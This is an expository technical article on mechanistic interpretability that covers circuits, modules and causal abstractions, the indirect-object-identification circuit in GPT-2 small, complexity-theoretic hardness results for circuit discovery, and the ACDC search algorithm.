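# Finding circuits, modules and causal abstractions in neural networks: how hard it is to draw the boundaries, and what the shortcuts assume

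## What does it mean to draw a boundary inside a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function built from a very large number of simple arithmetic steps. A training procedure adjusts the numbers in those steps, called parameters, until the outputs suit some task. Anyone with a copy of the trained network can read every parameter and intermediate result and still not know why a given input produces a given output. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by working out which of its parts produce that behaviour and what those parts compute.

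Most of this work begins by dividing the network into parts. Davies and Khakzar (2024) point out in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that billion-parameter models have millions of neurons, far too many to study one by one, and that there is no generally accepted method for picking the ones that matter. A researcher has to include some parts and leave out others, and the boundary is the line between them.

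### Units and the computation graph

A unit is the smallest part of a network that a search may include or leave out. The obvious candidate is the neuron, which multiplies each of its incoming numbers by a weight, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The weights are the same for every input, but the neuron's output, called its activation, changes with the input. Neurons make awkward units because a single neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives this as a reason why many researchers now work with features, which are patterns (often directions) in the activations of many neurons at once. Other researchers prefer larger units, such as whole layers. The choice of unit is called the granularity of the search, and it determines how finely a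 boundary can be drawn.

A network's computation graph has a node for every unit and an arrow wherever one unit's output enters another unit's calculation. The arrows never loop back on a single pass from input to output. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph, meaning some of the nodes and some of the arrows between them.

The standard example of a circuit comes from GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Like most language models since, it is a transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer adds to that list in two steps. First, the attention heads add their output: h′ = h + Attn(h). Then a block of ordinary neurons, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), adds its own: h″ = h′ + MLP(h′). Heads carry information from one token position to another,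 while MLPs work on each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the list at the final position into logits, one score for each token that could come next. Attn(h) is a sum with one term per head, so we can ask what a single head contributed. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, twelve in each of twelve layers.

### Circuits, modules and causal abstractions

A circuit is a subset of a network's units that a researcher proposes as the source of one behaviour, and its boundary separates those units from the rest of the network. The researcher has to specify the behaviour before drawing the boundary, which matches how philosophers of science talk about mechanisms generally. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism as a set of entities and activities whose organisation produces some phenomenon, and notes that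 the search for one typically starts by characterising the phenomenon.

A division into modules, unlike a circuit, includes every unit in the network. The aim is to group the units into blocks that interact more within themselves than with the rest of the network. The number of possible divisions grows even faster than the number of possible circuits. Ten units have 1,024 subsets but can be divided into blocks in 115,975 ways.

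To propose a causal abstraction, a researcher writes down a small causal model, perhaps a short program with a variable for "the name that occurs twice", and claims that a particular group of activations corresponds to that variable. If so, changing the activations should have the same effect as changing the variable. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, separate such an explanation into two parts, the algorithm that accounts for the behaviour and its location in the network.

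"Boundary" is a convenient word for what searches for circuits, modules and causal abstractions all look for, but it is not an established technical term for the three together. Published uses are narrower. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes one way of matching causal models to networks as optimisation over "intervention site boundaries". Boundless DAS, the method in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns "boundary indices" that mark off the part of the network's state belonging to a variable. *The Neuroscience Lens* compares circuit discovery with mapping the cerebral cortex, where neuroscientists place an area's boundary where several independent signals agree.

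### The indirect object identification circuit

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the natural next word, "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the part of GPT-2 small that does this. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the indirect object (Mary) minus the logit of the subject (John). Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the indirect object had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

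A simple way to solve the task is to list the names so far, cross out any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that the network does roughly this, and they found the heads responsible by working backwards from the output with a technique they call path patching. It is a form of activation patching, in which a researcher replaces a unit's activation in one run with its activation from a run on another input. For each head, they ran the model on an IOI sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, where no name repeats and so no answer stands out. They reran the original sentence with that head's activation taken from the copy and every other head held at its original value, so that the change could reach the output only directly or through MLPs. A large fall in the logit difference meant that the head mattered.

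Three heads in layers 9 and 10 stood out. A head's attention weights govern how much it copies from each earlier position, and these heads put most of their weight on the indirect object (0.59 on average). They also raised the logit of whatever name they attended to. Wang and colleagues called them name movers. In the next round of path patching, the researchers looked for heads that influence where the name movers attend and found four, in layers 7 and 8. In a further round, they found the heads that supply those four with the position of the repeated name.

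When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before took over the copying. Wang and colleagues suspect that dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network, made the model robust to losing components, but they did not confirm this. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, for a final total of 26 heads in seven classes.

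| Class | Heads | Function in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second mention of the subject, signal the position of the first |
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about a name onto the token that follows it |
| Induction | 4 | Signal the repeated name by another route, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name |
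| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name when the regular name movers are missing |

The abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* in the conference listing gives 28 heads, but the full text gives 26. The appendix identifies each one by layer and number, so 26 is the more reliable figure.

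The circuit contains 26 heads and leaves out the other 118. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the MLPs, the layer normalisation steps or the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into numbers), so all of these kept running in every test of the circuit. Removing every MLP except the one in the first layer lowers the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1, which means that the model then gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. The 26 heads therefore perform the task only together with these other components, which the search never considered excluding.

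### What every search has to settle first

Wang and colleagues had to choose four things before they could say which attention heads belonged to the circuit: a set of units, a rule for what happens outside the boundary, a test of success, and a preference among the candidates that pass the test. Searches for modules and causal abstractions require the same four choices.

Strictly speaking, the units were pairs of a head and a token position rather than whole heads, so a head may count as part of the circuit at the last word of the sentence and as outside it everywhere else. Counted this way, the circuit keeps 1.1% of the available pairs.

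A researcher cannot simply delete a head outside the circuit, because later parts of the network use its output. Researchers usually ablate it instead, replacing its activation with a value that carries no information about the current input. Wang and colleagues used each unit's average activation over sentences with three unrelated names, but other baselines are possible. Researchers searching for modules also need a rule for handling connections between blocks, and those testing a causal abstraction need one for handling the rest of the network while they change the activations under study.

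The test was faithfulness, the degree to which the circuit reproduces the full network's output. With everything outside the circuit ablated, the logit difference stayed within 0.46 of its original value, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. A test also requires a choice of inputs. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, call a circuit local if it has to match the network on a given finite set of inputs and global if it has to match on every possible input. The IOI result concerns sentences from 15 templates. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary a second time, the model itself predicted the wrong name 23% of the time, and some heads in the circuit attended to words that the original analysis had not covered. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior* (2024) argues that we learn little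 about the full model from an explanation confined to a few prompt formats.

A model's measured accuracy also depends on how its answers are scored. Wang and colleagues counted GPT-2 small as correct on an IOI prompt if it scored the right name above the other name. It did so 99.3% of the time, although the average probability it gave the right name was just 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses IOI as a test case, reports that the same model gets 79.7% of prompts right. The gap suggests a stricter scoring rule or different prompts.

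A search for faithful circuits needs some further preference, because the entire network is always faithful to itself and would otherwise count as an answer. Most researchers prefer small circuits. Adolfi and colleagues distinguish a minimal circuit, which stops working if you remove any set of its units, from a minimum circuit, which is the smallest of all the circuits that work. A network may contain many minimal circuits of quite different sizes. Some recent work drops the size requirement. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) does so on the grounds that finding minimal circuits is intractable, and accepts that circuits are then not unique, since one can always add a variable that contributes nothing.

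The IOI circuit shows how these choices can conflict. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers and a few others, and found it comparable in faithfulness to the full one. They kept the extra heads because they also wanted completeness, which means that the circuit and the full network should still perform alike after any further set of heads is removed from both. The smaller circuit quickly failed this test when they removed heads at random or a class at a time, because the full network had backups and the circuit did not. The 26-head circuit passed these tests. But when they searched specifically for damaging sets, both circuits failed about equally badly, with a discrepancy of up to 3.09 in the logit difference. The data also did not determine the number of backup heads. They say that they arbitrarily kept the eight that belonged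 to no other class and had an effect above 2%, and that the exact selection makes little difference to how the circuit behaves.

### A large search is not always a hard one

A computer could not try every possible circuit. With 144 heads, each either in or out, there are 2¹⁴⁴ subsets, or about 2 × 10⁴³. A machine that had tested a billion subsets a second since the Big Bang would have covered roughly one part in 5 × 10¹⁶ of them. If the units are instead pairs of a head and a token position, the number of subsets has around 700 digits. The completeness test only concerns subsets of the 26 heads already in the circuit, but testing them all would still require some 67 million comparisons, each over a whole set of sentences, so Wang and colleagues sampled subsets instead.

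These numbers don't by themselves show that circuit discovery is difficult, though they are often the first reason people give. In a city with a square street grid, 74 blocks on a side, there are also about 2 × 10⁴³ direct routes from one corner to the opposite corner. A navigation program can still find the fastest of them almost instantly, whatever the traffic on each block, because the fastest route to any junction passes through a neighbouring junction and reaches that neighbour by the fastest route there. The program stores one best time for each of the 5,625 junctions and never examines the vast majority of routes.

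The backup heads give us reason to doubt that circuit search has a shortcut of this kind. A backup head looks useless while the name movers are present but becomes important once they are gone. Its value depends on what else is in the circuit, so a program cannot just score the heads one at a time and keep the best. That rules out only one naive shortcut. Computational complexity theory provides the different kind of argument needed to show that no good shortcut exists.

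### P, NP and reductions

Complexity theorists ask how a method's running time grows with the size of the problem, n. If the time grows like a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, the method runs in polynomial time, and they count the problem as tractable. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps takes twice as long each time n increases by one. The class P contains the problems that some polynomial-time method solves, such as finding the fastest route between two places.

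NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where, if the answer is yes, somebody can prove it with a solution that a polynomial-time method can check. Adolfi and colleagues study a problem of this type: given a network, one input and a number u, is there a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the network's output on that input? Anyone who receives a candidate can count its neurons, run it once and compare. Finding the candidate is another matter. Whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions also has a quick method of solution, the question of whether P equals NP, is open, and nearly all experts expect the answer to be no. (For a global circuit even the check is a problem, since the candidate has to agree with the network on every possible input. Adolfi and colleagues also use classes above NP.)

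A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. No polynomial-time method solves it unless P equals NP. Proofs of NP-hardness use a reduction, which is a quick translation of one problem into another. Suppose a host with n acquaintances wants to invite at least k of them, no two of whom have quarrelled. The host could instead ask whether leaving out at most n − k people can remove at least one party to every quarrel. The two questions have the same answer, because a guest list contains no quarrelling pair exactly when the people left out include someone from every quarrel. The first problem is called independent set and the second vertex cover, and both are NP-hard.

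To prove that finding circuits is hard, a theorist takes a problem already known to be hard and translates each case of it into a neural network and a size limit, so that the network has a circuit within that limit exactly when the original case has a solution. A fast method for finding circuits would then also solve the hard problem quickly, and through it every problem in NP. Such a proof concerns the worst case, so it rules out a method that is fast and correct on every network but leaves open that some networks are easy.

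The difficulty of an NP-hard problem may also come from one aspect of it, which might be small in practice. In the party example, suppose the host is willing to leave out at most ten people. The host picks any two people who have quarrelled. One of them has to stay home, so the host tries both possibilities, and in each case does the same with a quarrel that remains. Each branch stops after at most ten exclusions, so there are at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 branches, whether the host has a hundred acquaintances or a hundred thousand. The exponential part of the running time depends only on the number of exclusions. Such a problem is called fixed-parameter tractable, meaning that its running time may be exponential in a chosen parameter but is polynomial in everything else.

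Whether a problem is fixed-parameter tractable depends on the parameter chosen. If the host wants instead to invite ten people out of 10,000, there are about 3 × 10³³ possible groups, and nobody knows a method whose running time grows steeply only with the number of people invited. This version is W[1]-hard, which is strong evidence that no such method exists, just as NP-hardness is strong evidence that a problem has no polynomial-time algorithm. For neural networks, Adolfi and colleagues consider the depth, the width, the total number of units, the numbers of input and output units, and the largest weight and bias, each measured both on the given network and on the circuit that the researcher asks for.

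## How hard is it to find the smallest circuit behind a behaviour?

No fast method can find the smallest circuit in every neural network unless P equals NP. Adolfi and colleagues proved this for the multi-layer perceptron, the plainest kind of network. They also tried the usual ways around such a result: looking only for small circuits, considering only shallow networks, accepting a circuit close to the smallest, and allowing occasional mistakes. These mostly don't help, although the proofs don't rule out finding near-smallest circuits as fully as the word "inapproximable" suggests.

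### The problem, stated exactly

In a multi-layer perceptron, the neurons sit in layers, and each neuron sends its output to the neurons in the next layer. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a fixed number called its bias. In every layer but the last, the neuron outputs this total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Neurons in the last layer output 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise.

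A circuit here is a subset of a network's neurons together with all the connections among them. It must include every input and output neuron. The bounded local sufficient circuit problem starts with a network M, an input x and a whole number u no larger than |M|, the number of neurons in M. The task is to find a circuit C of at most u neurons whose output C(x) equals the network's output M(x), or to report that none exists.

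The circuit has to produce the right output with the rest of the network removed. A fast method for checking whether such a circuit exists within a given size limit would also give us the size of the smallest one, because we could keep halving the range of possible sizes. For a network of 1,000 neurons, that takes about ten runs.

Adolfi and colleagues argue that their results are relevant to any search for circuits of individual neurons in a language model, because transformers contain multi-layer perceptrons. The theorems do not directly cover searches for circuits of whole attention heads, such as the one that produced the IOI circuit.

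### Turning a graph into a network

The proof starts from a problem called CLIQUE. Consider a graph with a dot (a vertex) for each person in a group and a line (an edge) between any two who know each other. A clique is a set of people who all know one another, and the problem is to decide whether the graph contains a clique of at least k people. This is the same as the party host's problem if we instead draw lines between people who have not quarrelled, because a guest list with no quarrels is then a clique. CLIQUE is therefore as hard as independent set, which is NP-hard.

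Adolfi and colleagues turn a graph with |V| vertices and |E| edges into a network of |V| + |E| + 2 neurons in four layers. A single input neuron feeds one neuron for each vertex. Each vertex neuron feeds the neurons for the edges that end at that vertex, and all the edge neurons feed a single output neuron. All connections have weight 1. The input and vertex neurons have a bias of 0. Each edge neuron has a bias of −1, so it is active only when it receives a 1 from both of its vertices. The output neuron has a bias of −(k(k − 1)/2 − 1), so the network outputs 1 only if at least k(k − 1)/2 edge neurons are active, which is the number of edges in a clique of k vertices. The size limit u is k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2, just enough for the edges and vertices of one clique plus the input and output neurons.

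Take four people, A, B, C and D. The first three all know each other, and D knows only C, so the graph is a triangle with one extra vertex hanging off it. For k = 3 the network has ten neurons, the output bias is −2, and the limit is eight neurons. With an input of 1, it behaves like this:

| Layer | Neurons | Bias | Output in the full network | Neurons in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | One | 0 | 1 | The same one |
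| Vertices | A, B, C, D | 0 | 1 each | A, B, C |
| Edges | AB, AC, BC, CD | −1 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 each | AB, AC, BC |
| Output | One | −2 | 4 − 2 = 2, so 1 | The same one (3 − 2 = 1, so 1) |

Removing D and CD leaves eight neurons, and the output is still 1. The triangle has given us a circuit within the limit.

The proof also needs the converse, that any circuit within the limit gives a triangle. Suppose some circuit of at most eight neurons outputs 1. It must contain at least three active edge neurons, and each of those needs both of its vertex neurons. The input and output neurons take two of the eight places and the edge neurons take at least three, which leaves at most three for vertex neurons. Three edges can run among three vertices only if the vertices form a triangle. There are 28 ways to choose six of the eight middle neurons, and in this network exactly one works.

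Now suppose that A knows D instead of C. The network still has ten neurons with the same biases, and it still outputs 1. But the four people now form a ring, which contains no triangle, and any three of its edges touch all four vertices. The smallest circuit therefore has nine neurons, one more than the limit of eight.

The same counting works for any graph and any k. Fewer than k vertices cannot have k(k − 1)/2 edges among them, so the circuit needs at least k vertex neurons. The size limit allows no more than k, so the circuit has exactly k, and every pair of them must share an edge. A program can build the network very quickly, so a fast method for finding circuits would also solve CLIQUE quickly. For example, a group of 1,000 people contains a clique of 20 exactly when a certain network has a circuit of at most 212 neurons, and there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ candidate groups of 20.

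Nobody would train a network like this to do anything useful, but for a worst-case proof that doesn't matter.

### One input, or every input

The local problem is NP-complete. It is NP-hard, and it is also in NP because running a candidate circuit once on x is enough to check it.

A program can quickly translate any problem in NP into satisfiability (SAT), the problem of choosing true or false for each variable in a logical formula so that the formula is true. SAT is also NP-complete, but people have worked on it for decades, and modern solvers often handle large formulas that arise in practice. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that interpretability researchers could use these solvers, but they don't report trying it.

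We can write the local and global problems side by side:

- Local: there is a C of at most u neurons such that C(x) = M(x).
- Global: there is a C of at most u neurons such that, for all x, C(x) = M(x).

The extra "for all" makes even the check slow. A network with 100 input neurons, each of them 0 or 1, has about 10³⁰ possible inputs, and nobody knows a general method that avoids going through roughly all of them. Problems of the form "is there a choice that works in all cases?", where each case is quick to test, make up a class called Σ₂ᵖ. This class contains NP, and most complexity theorists believe it is larger. The global circuit problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so if they are right, it cannot be quickly translated into SAT.

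The network built from CLIQUE shows only that the global problem is NP-hard, because it has one input neuron and so only two possible inputs, and on an input of 0 the network and all of its circuits output 0. To prove the stronger result, Adolfi and colleagues start from a problem about redundant conditions. The statement "it is raining, or it is not raining, or it is Tuesday" is always true, and it remains so without the part about Tuesday. In the general problem, we have a long list of conditions, each combining three facts, and we know that in every case at least one of them holds. The task is to decide whether some k of the conditions are enough to cover every case.

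The corresponding network has one input neuron per fact and two neurons per condition, and it outputs 1 on every input. An additional neuron ensures that a global circuit can leave out only the neurons for the conditions. A small enough circuit then exists exactly when there are k conditions such that every combination of facts meets at least one of them. To check a candidate, we would have to rule out any combination that meets none of its conditions.

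Adolfi and colleagues think this gap partly explains what other researchers have called interpretability illusions, where a circuit matches the model on the test data but fails elsewhere. The theorem seems a bit remote from those cases, because it follows from the definitions alone that a circuit can match on some sentences and fail on others. The theorem adds that requiring a guarantee for all inputs puts the search in what is probably a harder complexity class, so researchers should not expect to get one by running a local search on somewhat more data. Adolfi and colleagues proved the gap only for sufficient circuits and conjecture that it holds for other kinds.

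### Counting circuits

Even if finding the smallest circuit is hard in general, a rough search might find a good one if good ones are common, but Adolfi and colleagues show that counting them is hard too. In the network built from a graph, the circuits within the limit correspond one-to-one with the cliques of k people, so a method that counted the circuits would also count the cliques.

The class of counting problems that corresponds to NP is called #P ("sharp P"), and the local version of the count is #P-complete. This is a stronger result than NP-completeness because, by Toda's 1991 theorem, a fast algorithm for #P problems would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, in Σ₂ᵖ and in the classes above them in the polynomial hierarchy. The global count is at least as hard as any problem in #P. Counting minimal circuits, those from which we cannot remove any set of neurons, is no easier,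 with or without a limit on their size.

They leave open how hard it is to find a single minimal circuit of any size. Removing neurons one at a time until every further removal breaks the output isn't enough, because two neurons sometimes cancel each other out, so that removing either one changes the output but removing both does not. The remaining circuit can therefore contain sets of neurons that it doesn't need.

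### Small circuits and shallow networks

Researchers search for circuits in the hope that a small part of a network produces a given behaviour. If so, the search would be feasible as long as the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the size of the circuit.

The same reduction from CLIQUE makes this very unlikely. Suppose we look for a clique of ten people in a group. The resulting network has four layers, one input neuron and one output neuron, and no weight exceeds 1. The largest bias is 44 in absolute value, and the circuit we want has 57 neurons. These numbers stay the same whether the group has a hundred members or a million. A method whose running time grew steeply only with these quantities would therefore solve CLIQUE in a time that grows steeply only with the size of the clique, and CLIQUE with that parameter is W[1]-hard. So in general it doesn't help to require a shallow network,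 small weights and a tiny circuit all at once.

The width of the network does grow with the group, and so does the total number of neurons. With that total as the parameter, the problem is trivially fixed-parameter tractable, because a program can run every subset of the neurons once, and there are at most 2 to the power |M| subsets. That takes 1,024 runs for the ten-neuron network above and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for a network with 300 neurons. The result also holds for depth and width taken together, since their product limits the total. The theorems don't cover networks that are narrow but very deep.

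### What "inapproximable" covers

A researcher might accept a circuit that is only nearly the smallest. Adolfi and colleagues describe the problem of finding the smallest sufficient circuit as inapproximable under all five kinds of approximation they consider, though these are narrower than they may sound.

An additive guarantee means that the circuit a method finds is larger than the smallest one by at most a fixed number of neurons, say ten, however large the network. An approximation scheme is a family of polynomial-time methods, one for each margin of error. For example, one method finds a circuit within 10% of the smallest size, and another gets within 1% but may take far longer.

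The proof that rules out approximation schemes uses vertex cover, the problem of choosing as few vertices of a graph as possible so that every edge touches at least one of them. Theorists already knew that this problem has no approximation scheme unless P equals NP, even when no vertex has more than a few edges. The proof turns a graph with |V| vertices and |E| edges into a network with |V| + 2|E| + 2 neurons, one for each vertex and 2|E| + 2 others. Any circuit that gives the right output must keep all the others, and the vertices whose neurons it keeps must form a vertex cover. A circuit close to the smallest would therefore give a cover close to the smallest.

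This also rules out additive guarantees, at least for the local problem. Suppose a fast method always found a circuit with at most ten more neurons than the smallest one. If the smallest circuit has over a thousand neurons, ten extra add less than 1%. If it has a thousand or fewer, we could in principle try every subset of up to a thousand neurons, which takes polynomial time, though far too long to be practical. Together, these two cases would give an approximation scheme.

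The remaining three kinds allow for chance or error:

- a method that always runs in polynomial time and gives a wrong answer in only a small number of cases;
- a method that always runs in polynomial time and is right with high probability on each case;
- a method that is always right and runs in polynomial time with high probability.

For these, Adolfi and colleagues only sketch a proof, which relies on further conjectures besides P ≠ NP. The "small number" in the first kind limits the total count of mistakes the method makes among all cases of a given size. A method that failed on one network in a thousand would make an enormous number of mistakes by that count, but many researchers would still be very glad to have it.

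None of the theorems rules out a constant-factor guarantee for sufficient circuits, local or global. Such a guarantee would mean a fast method whose circuit is never more than, say, twice as large as the smallest one. A factor of two would be useful, because if the smallest circuit in a network of a million neurons had 500, the method would return at most 1,000. The vertex-cover argument cannot rule this out, because the smallest circuit in the networks it uses contains more than half of all the neurons (provided that every vertex in the graph has at least one edge), so keeping the entire network would meet the guarantee. This follows from how those networks are constructed and does not show that a good method exists.

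None of the five kinds relaxes faithfulness, either. The method may return too many neurons or fail occasionally, but a correct circuit must give exactly the network's output. In practice, researchers accept a looser match, as Wang and colleagues did with the IOI circuit. Adolfi and colleagues leave approximate outputs to future work and note that moving from exact to continuous values makes some problems in computer science much easier and leaves others just as hard.

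### Other things to ask of a network

Adolfi and colleagues define a series of "circuit queries", which are different things a researcher might look for in a network. Finding the smallest sufficient circuit is one of these queries, and most of them are about equally hard. In the table, "impossible" assumes the standard conjectures, either P ≠ NP or its counterpart for fixed-parameter problems.

| Query | What to find | On given inputs | On all inputs | Fast method within a constant factor |
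|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | At most u neurons that give the network's output by themselves | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Open |
| Ablation | At most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | Impossible |
| Clamping | At most u neurons that change the output when held at a given value | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | Impossible |
| Patching | At most k neurons that bring over the output from another input | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | Impossible |
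| Necessary circuit | At most k neurons that include a member of every sufficient circuit | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | Impossible |
| Robustness | Whether the output survives the removal of any k neurons from a chosen region | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in Π₂ᵖ | Open |
| Concept neurons | At least k neurons that are active on every example of a concept and on no other example | Polynomial time | Open | Not needed |

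In ablation, we remove a few neurons from an otherwise complete network and see whether the output changes. This is a weaker requirement than sufficiency, since the neurons don't have to produce the behaviour by themselves. The search is still hard because the effect can depend on the combination of neurons removed. In the networks used for the proof, removing a small set changes the output only if its neurons are related in the right way, and there are a huge number of sets to check.

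The clamping problem is similar, except that we fix the chosen neurons at some value instead of removing them. It is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output).

In the patching problem, the network gives different outputs on two inputs, x and y. We run it on x but give some neurons the activations they had on y, and we want to obtain the output for y by changing as few neurons as possible. The proof that this is hard uses dominating sets. A set of people is dominating if everyone else knows somebody in it. Adolfi and colleagues' construction turns the graph of A, B, C and D with the triangle into a network of 17 neurons, in which patching one neuron is enough because C knows everyone. If the four people stand in a ring instead, nobody knows all the others, so we have to patch two neurons. Finding the smallest dominating set in a large graph is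 notoriously hard, even when we know that the set is small.

A necessary circuit is a set of neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit, not counting the input and output neurons, which belong to every circuit by definition. Removing a necessary circuit always changes the output, because otherwise the remaining neurons would be a sufficient circuit that doesn't overlap it. But a set whose removal changes the output isn't always necessary, because some smaller part of the remaining network may still be able to produce the original output. Necessary circuits would be valuable in networks with backups. The three name movers in GPT-2 small, for example, were not necessary in anything like this sense, because the backup heads could replace them. But even for a single input, the obvious way to check a candidate is to compare it with every sufficient circuit, and Adolfi and colleagues show only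 that the problem is in Σ₂ᵖ, not that it is in NP.

Robustness is a yes-or-no question about a chosen region of the network: can we remove any k neurons from it, in any combination, without changing the output? One damaging combination is enough to prove a "no", while proving a "yes" seems to require checking every combination. Problems where a "no" is easy to prove in this way make up the class coNP, the mirror image of NP (and Π₂ᵖ is likewise the mirror image of Σ₂ᵖ). The query is tractable if the region is small, because we can then try every combination, however large the rest of the network is. For 20 neurons that means about a million runs on each input. To guarantee robustness for all inputs, the number of input neurons must also be small. An exhaustive completeness test of the IOI circuit would be the same type of search.

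Concept neurons are easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues call them gnostic neurons, the artificial counterparts of the "grandmother cells" discussed in neuroscience, which would respond to one particular person and nothing else. The researcher supplies a set of inputs that contain the concept, a set that do not, and a threshold. A program runs the network on all the inputs, records every activation, and keeps the neurons that reach the threshold on every input in the first set and on none in the second. Because it checks each neuron separately, the time it takes grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. The search would still be fast if we also required that ablating each neuron by itself affect the behaviour. There is also a fast method for finding what they call quasi-minimal circuits, which need not be the smallest.

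The last column of the table differs from the summary published by Adolfi and colleagues, which uses the letter c for one of five kinds of approximation and explains it as additive error. For ablation, clamping, patching and necessary circuits, the proofs give a more useful result: they rule out any method that stays within a constant *factor* of the smallest answer. The reductions for these queries turn a graph with a dominating set of size k (or a similar object) into a network where the answer also has size exactly k, with no block of compulsory neurons to make the error proportionally smaller. For robustness, the summary lists approximation as an open problem, but the proofs rule out methods that get the largest safe k right to within a constant number of neurons, so only constant factors remain open. Oddly, this leaves the central problem, finding a small sufficient circuit, as the one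 hard search in the series for which a constant-factor guarantee is still conceivable.

### Explaining a decision by its input

Complexity theorists studied explanations based on a neural network's input before anyone applied these methods to circuits. One such explanation is a sufficient reason, a set of input features that settles a decision whatever values the other features take. If a bank's model rejects an application and would reject any other with the same income and debts, then income and debts are a sufficient reason. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compared how hard such questions are to answer for multi-layer perceptrons and for simpler models. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) added a comparison of local and global explanations in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, and the distinction between local and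 global circuits is adapted from theirs.

To cover sufficient reasons, we drop the input neuron from the network built from CLIQUE and make the vertices the inputs, all set to 1. In the graph with the triangle, fixing A, B and C keeps three edge neurons active and the output at 1, whatever the value of D. In the ring, no three inputs are enough, because setting the fourth to 0 leaves only two active edge neurons. Adolfi and colleagues use this construction to show that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer, which tightens the earlier results.

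The smallest set of input features that settles a decision is hard even to approximate. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021) studied sets of features that settle a decision with at least a given probability. They showed that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α above zero, where d is the total number of features. Returning all the features already guarantees a factor of d, so almost no better guarantee is possible. Nothing this strong is known for sufficient circuits from the work of Adolfi and colleagues, and it is unsettled whether a polynomial-time method can guarantee even a circuit within a factor of two of the smallest.

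A sufficient reason has to hold for every value of the remaining features, so checking one may mean trying them all, whereas a sufficient circuit has to hold for only one setting of the remaining neurons. That setting is zero, because removing a neuron has the same effect on later sums as setting its activation to zero. Zero-ablation is therefore part of the definition of the problem. It makes a candidate circuit quick to check, but many researchers object to it. A neuron may never take the value zero in normal operation, and the circuit's behaviour when all the other neurons are set to zero may be a poor guide to what it does inside the working network.

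The patching problem avoids the arbitrary zero by taking its activations from real inputs. But the researcher has to choose which inputs, x and y, to compare before searching for the smallest set of neurons. A different y could lead to a different set, and no method for solving the problem would tell us which y to use. The problem also doesn't quite cover the baseline that Wang and colleagues used, an average over many sentences.

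## What do fast search methods guarantee about the circuits they return?

Fast search methods do not guarantee the smallest circuit. Their guarantees depend largely on whether adding units to a working circuit can stop it from working. If adding units never breaks a working circuit, a search that removes one unit at a time always ends with a circuit that has no superfluous units, although a smaller circuit may exist elsewhere in the network. Otherwise, the same search may keep a thousand units when one would be enough.

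### Removing one edge at a time

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by hand, through many rounds of patching. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC. The researcher still chooses the behaviour, the prompts and the granularity, and supplies a corrupted version of each prompt that does not elicit the behaviour. ACDC keeps or removes edges, the arrows of the computation graph. It removes an edge from one component to another by giving the receiving component the activation that the sender had on the corrupted prompt.

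The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the whole network and sort its components from the output back to the input.
2. Take the next component and temporarily remove one of its incoming edges.
3. Measure how far the output probabilities now are from those of the full network. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, make the removal permanent. Otherwise, put the edge back.
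5. Repeat until every edge has had its turn.

GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges at the granularity that Conmy and colleagues used, so a run of ACDC needs at most about 32,000 tests. One of their tasks was to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. On this task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. Those edges covered all five types of component in the circuit found by hand.

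The threshold τ limits how much each removal can raise the divergence, but not the total increase. Removing 31,932 edges with τ = 0.01 could in principle raise the divergence to about 319, so the bound is too loose to be useful. A researcher has to measure the final divergence separately, as Conmy and colleagues did on held-out prompts for one of their tasks.

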